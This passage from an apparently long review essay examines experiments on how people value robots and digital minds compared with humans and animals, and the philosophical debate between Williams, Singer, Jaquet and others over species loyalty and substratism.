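Two days earlier, all participants had filled in a version of the Speciesism Scale with "robots" in place of "animals". People with higher scores, about 65% of the sample, rated the robot's service 1.27 points lower than the human's, while the others rated the two about equally. De Freitas and colleagues see this as evidence of speciesism. However, someone who thinks robots feel nothing would also agree that robots "will always count for less than humans", so the scale cannot distinguish scepticism from substratism.

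None of these five experiments measured moral weight. Most of the questions were about comfort or service, and a customer can prefer a human pharmacist without thinking that a robot's interests count for less.

### Motive or honest doubt

De Freitas and colleagues argue that people judge humanlike robots irrationally and "deny them capabilities as it suits them". They suggest that people want to favour their own species and to avoid feeling uncomfortable about using robots for unpleasant work, much as meat-eaters may play down the minds of the animals they eat. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) also draws on the case of animals and includes economic factors among the influences on people's beliefs about AI.

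Study 6 tests the second motive. All 519 participants in the final sample read about robots that were "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally", and watched a video in which one introduced itself. One group learned nothing more. Another read that the robots' parts slowly wear out until the robots die, and a third read that the robots work in radioactive mines too dangerous for humans, where radiation kills them early. Participants then rated how well the robots would understand being harmed and how wrong it would be to mistreat them.

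| What participants read | Understands harm (0–100) | Moral concern (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| The robots wear out and die | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| The robots die early in radioactive mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

People felt less moral concern for the mining robots than for the other robots (d = 0.57 and 0.50) and thought the mining robots understood harm less well (d = 0.25 and 0.30). Mentioning death did not by itself make a significant difference.

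This is some evidence of motivated denial, but honest reasoning could produce the same result. The text described the mining robots as designed for the mines. Engineers have good reason not to make a robot built for deadly work understand its own destruction, so participants with no motive to deny anything might still infer that it has a simpler mind. The researchers could have ruled out this explanation by describing a single model of robot, with each robot assigned by lottery to an office or a mine. Participants could then infer nothing about a robot's mind from its job, so lower ratings for the mining robots would be much stronger evidence of a motive.

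Beliefs about the robots' minds also explained little of the lower moral concern. In the mediation analysis, they account for 4.17 of the 15.8 points between the mining robots and the first group (about a quarter), and 4.96 of the 14.2 points between the mining robots and those that wear out (about a third). Participants may have thought that sending robots into a deadly mine is acceptable because it keeps people out.

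Even if motive caused the whole drop in the ratings of robots' minds, the drop was only about 7 points. The group that read nothing about mines already rated the robots' understanding of harm at 47 out of 100. A wish to favour humans could have lowered that rating too, but so could honest doubt, because the descriptions defined "indistinguishable" by behaviour. Participants read that the robots would look and move like humans, hold long conversations and do everything humans can do, but not that the robots felt pain.

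De Freitas and colleagues write that they held capabilities constant between robots and humans, but they held only outward abilities constant. Experts disagree about whether a machine with those abilities would also be conscious. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that consciousness depends on biology, and a participant who agrees with them is not irrational to doubt that the robot feels. The results of Study 4 support this interpretation. Someone motivated to protect human uniqueness should resist an argument that makes robots seem more threatening to it, yet people became more willing to believe in conscious robots after a professor argued for the idea, even though the argument also increased the perceived threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08).

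### Digital humans with human feelings

For a 2024 online study, researchers recruited 400 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and politics, and excluded three for incomplete answers. Participants read about chimpanzees and about "digital humans", future simulations of a human's body and brain in exact detail. The researchers told them that both had the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as typical humans.

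Participants rated each being's intelligence, its capacity to suffer, and how bad it would be to harm it, on scales from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the same as for a typical human. They then discussed one of the two beings with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming that being would be as wrong as harming a human. After four rounds of conversation, participants could revise their answers. The table shows the average answers of those who discussed each being.

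| Compared with a typical human | Chimpanzee, before | Chimpanzee, after | Digital human, before | Digital human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 80.3 |

Before the conversation, participants thought that harming a digital human was about half as bad as harming a chimpanzee, although they considered the digital human more intelligent. They rated its capacity to suffer at only 54, right after reading that this capacity was the same as a human's. They came much closer to accepting the same statement about the chimpanzee.

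The conversation raised the harm rating by 12.5 points for digital humans (d = 0.59) and by 3.7 for chimpanzees (d = 0.36). The rating for chimpanzees may have risen less only because it had less room to rise. The researchers think some or much of the change may come from participants giving the answer they thought was expected. After a long argument for one side, participants saw their old answers next to an invitation to change them.

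The researchers attribute the low value placed on digital humans mainly to scepticism. In a regression, harm seemed 0.65 points worse for each extra point of capacity to suffer, but only 0.12 points worse for each extra point of intelligence. An analysis of participants' messages also suggested that most were about whether the being could suffer.

Their figures allow a rough check of this conclusion. Before the conversation, the digital human was 33.6 points behind the chimpanzee in capacity to suffer and 19.4 points ahead in intelligence:

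0.65 × 33.6 − 0.12 × 19.4 ≈ 19.5

The actual gap in how bad people rated harming them was 39.5 points, so these beliefs explain about half of it. The ratings are noisy, so scepticism may well explain most of the gap. But the other 20 points could also reflect a good deal of substratism, and the researchers call for more work to separate the two.

The published mediation analysis estimates that changed beliefs about suffering raised harm ratings by 5.92 points for chimpanzees and 0.60 points for digital humans. These labels are probably swapped, since the chimpanzee's rating rose by only 3.7 points in total. If so, changed beliefs account for nearly half of the 12.5-point rise for digital humans, similar to the share in the rough calculation.

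The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. The standard deviation for capacity to suffer was 36.5 for the digital human and 17.3 for the chimpanzee. Many people must have thought that digital humans would feel very little, and many others that they would feel about as much as anyone.

### Exact copies of a human brain

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a later paper by Ladak and Caviola, shows that doubt about AI consciousness is hard to remove. It reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola describes the main experiment in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an interview for a podcast on machine consciousness.

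More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a video call. Emma was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that she was an AI. They then rated from 0 to 100 the extent to which Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have real feelings. There were six groups. The first read a basic description, the next four each read what the previous group had read plus one more detail, and the sixth read a different life story. The table gives the approximate averages as Caviola describes them, with ChatGPT at about 10, the ant at about 45 and the human near 100.

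| What the group read | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Emma seems human on a video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
| They talk every day for a year and form a strong bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| She has a robotic body that looks and moves like a human's | Level with the ant |
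| She is a childhood friend whose brain surgeons replaced with chips, neuron by neuron | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

In the last version, Emma keeps her own body and memories. Each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, she reports at every step that she feels the same, and all experts agree that she is conscious. Little except the material of her brain has changed. Yet the average participant thought she had lost much of her capacity to feel.

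This shows that people's doubts depend on what a mind is made of, but it is not substratism in the moral sense, because participants judged how much Emma feels, not how much her feelings matter. A person who thinks that only living neurons can produce feelings might give her full moral weight if they learned that she does feel. But someone who cares less about machines may also find it convenient to believe that they feel nothing.

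Caviola also reports in PRISM's interview that many participants gave Emma quite high ratings, while many others stayed extremely sceptical whatever they read. He adds that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about technology that doesn't exist yet, and that their opinions could change quickly once they form real bonds with such systems.

Other surveys make the public seem less sceptical. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo says that, for most of the general public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". PRISM reports her finding that 67% of Americans attribute some form of consciousness to language models. Caviola's explanation is that people who are slightly unsure will choose a number a little above zero. They then count as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT, even if they think an ant has far more.

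Survey answers also depend on how consciousness is defined. Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. But when Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 838 Americans for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median estimate was a 30% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, according to *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026). Their definition of subjective experience included visual and auditory experiences as well as feelings, and some people may find it easier to believe that a machine could see than that it could suffer.

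### What describing an AI as sentient changes

If scepticism is the main obstacle, describing an AI as sentient should make people care about it more, at least when they believe the description. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested related descriptions in a conjoint experiment. They showed each of 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of artificial beings with randomly combined features, and asked which one in each pair would be more wrong to harm. Combining the features at random let the researchers estimate the effect of each one separately.

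All 11 features affected people's choices. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that expressed emotions "to a great extent" than one that did not express them at all. The effect was 23.7 points for acting on moral judgements, 18.4 for recognising emotions in others and 17.6 for cooperating with humans. Autonomy, meaning the ability to act without human control, added 10.6 points. A humanlike body added 15.9 points compared with having no body, even though it is not a mental capacity. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a bias towards things that look human.

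Ladak and colleagues described how the AIs behave and avoided saying that they feel anything, because some people think AIs can't feel. A participant might therefore have chosen the AI that acted more emotional without believing that it had emotions. Participants also had to choose one being from each pair, even if they thought that harming either was fine. The results show which AIs people care about more, but not how much they care about any of them compared with a human.

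In one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 256 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary digital assistant. Some read that Corion had no moods or emotions. Others read that it had a wide range of them and had recently felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze entered the room. The average rating of Corion's sentience was 6 out of 100 in the first group and 69 in the second, a very large effect (d = 2.91).

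Moral consideration changed little. On 1-to-7 scales, agreement with statements such as that AIs deserve respect rose by about 0.3 points (d = 0.24, p = .054), and agreement that fairness considerations apply to AIs rose by about 0.4 (d = 0.26, p = .036). In a separate experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised both measures somewhat more (d = 0.44 and 0.33).

Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience increased moral consideration in both experiments, with effects equivalent to a d of about 0.2 to 0.4. Moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither capacity, and was not significantly higher when it had both than when it was only sentient. Pauketat and colleagues also report an average d of 0.90 for sentience across their experiments, but this figure includes effects on how much of a mind Corion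 seemed to have, and is much larger than the effect on moral consideration.

These small effects do not show that people withhold concern from an AI they believe to be sentient, because the sentience questions were about Corion, an imaginary assistant, while the moral questions were about "robots/AIs" in general. Believing that Corion is sentient is no reason to treat real AIs better. In the 2024 study, people rated the suffering of a digital human and the wrongness of harming that same digital human, and the two ratings rose together by similar amounts.

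Participants' rating of 69 for Corion may also overstate what they believed. The text presented Corion's feelings as facts, so someone could give a high rating just to show that they had read it. Ladak and Caviola asked about Emma's "real feelings" and also had participants rate an ant and a human, which makes it harder to answer as if the story were true.

### Sparing a machine that feels nothing

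People can show concern for an AI without believing that it feels. In an experiment by Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis, Americans chatted with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and able to suffer. In each of three rounds, they could earn five extra cents by pressing a button that made it respond as if in pain. Most participants rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, before and after. Yet on average they pressed the button in only 1.4 of the three rounds according to PRISM's interview, or 1.8 according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025).

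When the researchers told another group that the replies had been written in advance, people were entirely willing to press the button, so the unpleasantness of reading the replies does not explain the reluctance. Many of those who had held back said that the AI probably couldn't suffer but that they didn't want to be the kind of person who would do it. This resembles Kant's reason for being kind to animals, and does not amount to giving the AI moral status.

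Such reactions complicate any study that measures a being's moral status by asking how wrong it would be to harm it. Some of the 44 points that participants gave to harming a digital human may have come from people who thought the digital human felt nothing but found cruelty distasteful. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* also raises the opposite possibility, that people will grant an AI little or no moral status even when they perceive it as sentient, as many already do with animals.

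### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between a human and an AI they accepted as equally sentient. The 2024 study of digital humans came closest, because participants were told that digital humans had an equal capacity to suffer and were asked whether they agreed. But most of its results combine participants who agreed with those who did not, and nobody had to choose whom to save. Caviola and colleagues' review lists seven pieces of social-science research on digital minds from 2025, including surveys of experts and the public and a study of which features of a chatbot's text make it seem conscious. It does not describe any of them as testing such a choice.

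The 2024 researchers' data are online, so a first answer may not need a new experiment. Researchers could apply the check from the first chimpanzee study, keeping only participants who rated the digital human's capacity to suffer less than 5 points below a typical human's. If these participants also rated harming it as nearly as bad as harming a human, scepticism about digital suffering would explain most of the low average. If they rated the harm at 60 or 70, some of them would be discounting a being whose suffering they accepted. However, people who believe in digital suffering may also be unusually sympathetic to machines, so their answers could make substratism look rarer than it would be if everyone believed in digital suffering.

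## What the preference implies for valuing digital minds

The experiments with chimpanzees and aliens are some evidence of how people would treat a digital mind that they believed felt as much as a human does. They bear on how people ought to treat it only when combined with moral premises.

### Accepting that digital minds feel

People seem to value digital minds so little in large part because they doubt that these minds are sentient, but even without that doubt they might still care more about humans. Most participants in Study 1a saved the human even though they had read that the chimpanzee could suffer just as much.

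People could also remain loyal to humans even if they were convinced that machines can feel. By the earlier estimate, loyalty accounted for most of the preference when a human had to choose between a human and an Atlan. If people feel the same loyalty when the alternative is a machine, most of the preference would remain.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The experts expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, but to greatly underestimate how much welfare these minds are capable of. They also expected moderate support for basic protections against harm and only limited support for full civil rights.

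### Like aliens or like animals

How strongly people favour humans over digital minds may depend on whether they see digital minds as more like aliens or more like animals. In Study 2, participants favoured the human over an equally capable monkey about twice as strongly as they favoured the human over an equally capable Atlan, a member of an advanced species.

Like aliens, digital minds would be able to argue their own case. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams observes that oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, but that animals never can and always depend on humans as their trustees. Most experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected that a sizable number of digital minds would consistently claim, without prompting, to have experiences or to deserve legal protection.

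Digital minds, like farm animals, would be useful to people. Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which meat-eaters who read ethical arguments for vegetarianism endorsed speciesist beliefs more strongly than those who read health arguments, apparently to relieve the discomfort of eating meat. People who depend on the cheap labour of digital minds would face a similar conflict, and some might resolve it by deciding that digital minds matter less.

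Most people might also rarely meet a digital mind. The median expert expected only 10% of digital minds to be designed for social interaction with humans, although about a third of the experts expected most of them to be designed for it. The experts also thought the first digital minds would most likely be AI systems based on machine learning rather than simulations of human brains. People may find it harder to feel kinship or species loyalty toward a system that was not copied from a person.

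Psychologists could test which comparison is closer by asking people to choose between a human and a digital mind that they accept as equally sentient. Some participants would read that the digital mind lives independently, and others that a company owns it and sells its work. A much stronger preference for the human in the second group would suggest that usefulness leads people to value digital minds more like animals.

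### How many digital minds there could be

Someone who gives humans slightly more weight than digital minds and someone who gives humans absolute priority would both save one human over one digital mind. If the choice were between one human and many digital minds, the first person might save the digital minds, but the second would still save the human.

Let w be the number of digital minds with human-level welfare that together count for as much as one human. Then N of these minds count for as much as N / w humans. The table shows how many humans a billion digital minds would count for, and how many digital minds it would take to equal a human population of eight billion.

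| Value of w | What a billion digital minds count for | Digital minds needed to equal 8 billion humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weight) | 1 billion humans | 8 billion |
| 4 (a weight of one quarter) | 250 million humans | 32 billion |
| 100 (a weight of one hundredth) | 10 million humans | 800 billion |
| Infinite (absolute priority for humans) | Less than one human | No number is enough |

A weight of one quarter is only an illustration. It is close to the Spanish adults' average balance point of about four monkeys to one person, but that figure may not apply to digital minds.

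If the number of digital minds keeps growing, any finite discount only delays the point at which they outweigh humans. If their number doubled every year while the human population stayed the same, giving each digital mind a quarter of a human's weight would delay that point by two years, and giving each a hundredth would delay it by less than seven years. If humans had absolute priority, no number of digital minds would outweigh even one human.

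Doubting that digital minds are sentient can affect a decision in the same way as giving them less weight. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a billion digital minds can feel, and who would give them the same weight as humans if they can, might count them as 100 million humans. Someone who is certain they can feel but gives each a tenth of a human's weight might count them the same way. The two people would agree about policy today, but strong evidence of sentience would change only the first person's view.

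A billion is the figure that emerged from the survey by Caviola and Saad. The median estimates suggested that within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This forecast depends on several assumptions that the survey asked the experts to make:

- The first digital mind is an AI system based on machine learning, and people create it by 2040.
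- Only computer systems with subjective experience count, and only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.
- Only digital minds created by a civilisation from Earth count.

The experts were far from certain that the first assumption would hold. Their median probability that digital minds would be created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100. The estimate of a billion by 2045 therefore applies only if digital minds arrive fairly soon. It measures total capacity rather than the number of minds, so fewer minds with greater capacities could also add up to a billion. But most of the experts doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first ten years.

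The choice of experts probably raised the forecasts. Caviola and Saad recruited many of them through digital minds research groups and AI organisations, and warn that the sample likely overrepresents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. But even if the figure is a hundred times too high, there would be ten million digital minds, which would count for as much as 2.5 million humans if each had a quarter of a human's weight.

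Digital minds with a capacity for welfare could still have bad lives. The experts leaned only slightly towards thinking that the lives of digital minds would be good overall, and some expected suffering from neglect, mistreatment or training. If a billion digital minds were miserable, someone who gave each one a quarter of a human's weight would count their misery as equal to that of 250 million humans. Someone who gave humans absolute priority in everything, not only in matters of life and death, would put one human's minor comfort ahead of relieving that misery.

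### Choosing who should exist

In a rescue dilemma, the individuals already exist, and the one left behind loses their future. Other decisions will affect which beings come to exist. If people have human children instead of creating digital minds, no digital mind dies or loses anything. It is also less clear how loyalty applies, since the humans who would benefit do not yet exist.

Someone who would save a human from a fire before a digital mind might be content with a future populated mostly by digital minds, provided that no living human is worse off. Someone else might flip a coin to decide which to save but still want humanity to continue because they love human culture or want descendants. A person who gives a digital mind a quarter of the weight of a human in rescues need not think that four billion happy digital minds would make as good a future as one billion happy humans. They may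 think that helping those who exist is important without thinking that adding more happy beings makes the world better.

*The Human Prejudice* includes a story that combines the two kinds of choice. In it, benevolent and farsighted aliens conclude that human prejudices cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks that opponents of speciesism might have to agree with the aliens. But a reader who sides with the humans may object only to the killing, and might not mind if other beings peacefully took their place.

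An experiment on future populations would need to rule out that objection. Participants could compare two futures beginning after everyone now alive has died of old age, one with ten billion humans and the other with ten billion digital minds whose lives are equally good. For other participants, the digital future would have twenty billion minds, or ten billion with better lives than the humans. Another group would compare humans with Atlans, which would show whether people want humans in particular to continue or only object to artificial successors. All participants would also answer a rescue dilemma, so researchers could measure how closely the two preferences correlate.

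Caviola and Saad asked their experts whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Opinions were mixed and leaned slightly towards good. Supporters wanted more time to prepare, while opponents worried that after a delay digital minds would arrive in more dangerous circumstances. These reasons are about timing and risk, so we can infer little from the answers about whether the experts would prefer a human or a digital population.

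### Williams's defence of putting humans first

Williams defends the preference for humans as a form of loyalty. He notes that when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking whether each person is rational or self-aware. Critics such as Singer reply that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white", and that a preference without a good reason is a prejudice.

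Williams answers that racism and sexism usually work differently from the preference for humans. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they made further claims, such as that women or black people were less intelligent, and those claims were false. People who put humans first rarely offer a further reason, and being human seems to serve as a reason by itself. Williams admits that the preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

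Williams then asks critics why rationality and self-awareness should matter more than being human. They could answer that people value these qualities, but people also value being human. They could instead answer that the universe is better for containing these qualities, an idea Williams mocks as their "being cheered on by the universe". That answer relies on the same belief in absolute importance that the critics accuse others of holding.

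Singer's view is mainly about suffering, so Williams also considers the Ideal Observer, an imaginary impartial figure who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare for a human, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet to end the suffering. This argument assumes that the observer takes in only suffering, and one who also took in every pleasure might want the planet to survive.

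Williams imagines aliens who want to run human society for its own good. Some humans would collaborate with them, and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, which Williams considers a coherent moral idea that people already use. People rarely have to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species in return.

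*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends this position. It holds that being human can be one moral consideration among others, but that a nonhuman might still have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. Grau does not try to settle when being human should count or how much, so the paper gives no value for w.

### Replies to Williams

Hopster connects Singer's principle of equal consideration for similar interests to the widely shared values of fairness and non-discrimination. The principle allows different treatment. Two starving animals may need different food, but their hunger matters equally if they suffer equally. On this principle, loyalty to humans cannot make a human's pain count for more than the same pain in another being.

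Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist whose criticisms Grau discusses, denies that critics need to believe in a cosmic order. He says they can appeal to qualities that people value and to the badness of suffering. Grau accepts that someone can value sentience without valuing humanity as such, but thinks that this person's values have no firmer foundation than Williams's.

Savulescu also argues that the difference between racism and the preference for humans is accidental, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no further justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, and that an accidental fact about people can still be a deep one. This reply defends Williams's description but doesn't help justify the preference. A racist who offered no further justification would still be wrong, so loyalty to humans can't be acceptable just because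 people offer no further justification for it.

*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of university teaching notes, identifies the remaining dispute as why some group loyalties are acceptable and others are not. The notes raise the possibility that relationships justify loyalty. But most humans are strangers to one another, and some people may become closer to a digital mind than to almost any human. Loyalty based on relationships would then sometimes favour the digital mind.

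### Is the preference a product of tribalism?

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet tries to resolve this conflict of intuitions with a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. In Jaquet's example, Pam sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table and then remembers that she has eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms. She no longer has a good reason to believe the kangaroo is there, although it still might be.

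Jaquet thinks that tribalism has a similar effect on the belief that humans matter more than animals. People sort themselves and others into groups and favour their own, even when an experimenter has formed the groups at random. People seem to treat animals as an outgroup too. In one experiment that Jaquet cites, British participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English names.

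Jaquet gives two reasons why tribalism is an unreliable source of moral beliefs. It evolved because it helped members of a tribe to cooperate, whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. It has also produced many false beliefs, including racist ones.

Jaquet argues that cognitive dissonance about eating meat is, like tribalism, an unreliable influence on the belief that humans matter more, and suggests subtracting the effect of both. Suppose someone is 90% confident in this belief, and tribalism and dissonance each contribute 25 percentage points. The justified confidence would be at most 90 − 25 − 25 = 40%, so the person should no longer hold the belief. Jaquet expects the real figure to be below 50% as well, but has no measurements of the two contributions. The subtraction is also correct only if the contributions don't overlap.

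One objection is that tribalism may also produce true beliefs, such as the belief that people owe more to their friends and family than to strangers. Jaquet answers that these beliefs come from evolved tendencies other than tribalism, and that they may also be unjustified. The second answer is hard to accept, because few people would give up the belief that parents have special duties to their children.

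Another objection is that all moral beliefs might have evolved, including the belief that speciesism is wrong. The argument would then undermine both sides equally. Jaquet replies that there is much stronger evidence that tribalism evolved than that the moral sense as a whole did. Moral judgement may be part of a general ability to reason, which can lead people to truths that were no use to their ancestors, just as eyesight lets them see the stars.

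The experiments with children make it harder to argue that tribalism is the main cause of the preference. If it were, children should put humans first about as strongly as adults do, because, as Jaquet points out, infants already prefer members of their own group and young children distinguish sharply between humans and animals. But the American children studied by Wilks and colleagues valued people and dogs about equally. The preference's late development fits better with dissonance over eating meat, or with learning from other people.

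Speciesist views correlate modestly with other prejudices. In a study of 257 people described by Kahane and Caviola, the correlation was .32 with racist attitudes and .41 with sexist attitudes. Racism was thus associated with about 10% of the variation in speciesism, and sexism with about 17%. A common cause could explain these correlations, but most of the variation in speciesism must have other sources.

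Even a successful debunking argument might not refute Williams's position, because it would undermine the belief that humans matter more, and Williams claims only that they matter more to other humans. He could accept that group loyalty causes the preference, since he defends group loyalty. A simple bias towards humans would also not explain why many participants in Study 3b wanted an Atlan rescuer to save the Atlan. Jaquet could respond that tribal psychology also includes rules about loyalty, but would then need to show that all such rules are unreliable, not only the racist ones.

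Jaquet recognises that the argument alone does not prove that humans and animals matter equally. For that conclusion, Jaquet relies on two remaining intuitions: that people should not treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as they treat animals, and that merely biological properties are morally irrelevant. The intuition about aliens still allows people to give humans considerable priority, since someone can treat aliens far better than animals and still save a human first. The intuition about biology has wider consequences because it would also count against substratism.

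### What each position implies for a digital mind

The table compares three positions on a digital mind whose welfare equals a human's, assuming the human and the digital mind would lose equally if not rescued.

| Position | A human rescuer | A digital rescuer | What a billion digital minds count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for like interests (Singer) | Has no reason to favour either | Has no reason to favour either | A billion humans |
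| Loyalty to one's own kind (Williams) | May save the human | May save the digital mind | Williams gives no figure |
| Humans count for more whoever is choosing | Should save the human | Should save the human | Less than a billion humans |

Kagan's personism would lead to the same conclusion as Singer's principle here, provided that the digital mind is self-conscious and rational. In practice, Singer's principle might sometimes favour the human. If engineers could restore a digital mind from a backup, it would lose less in a fire than a human who died, although its pain would matter as much as the human's.

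Williams's position does not justify indifference to digital minds. He considers sympathy for other creatures part of a humane outlook, and thinks critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies towards animals. He also says that the only question that can arise between humans and animals is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot take part in the discussion. Digital minds could take part, so humans would have to work out with them how to live together. But Williams uses "human being" to mean an animal of the human species, so a simulated human would not qualify, no matter how closely it resembled the original person.

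Singer and Williams disagree about whether loyalty to one's species is a good reason to favor humans, and experiments on people's choices cannot settle this. Even if an experiment proved that loyalty fully explains the preference, Singer could still call the preference a bias, and Williams could say the result confirmed his account.

Experiments can still test the factual claims on which moral arguments depend. Hopster suggests that speciesist intuitions would be less credible if they were quick reactions that people rejected only after sustained reflection. Caviola and Capraro found evidence against this pattern, since relying on reason strengthened the preference for humans, but their experiments did not match the mental capacities of the humans and nonhumans. A study that did would be a fairer test, though its result would affect the moral argument only for people who already think that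 reflection makes moral beliefs more reliable.
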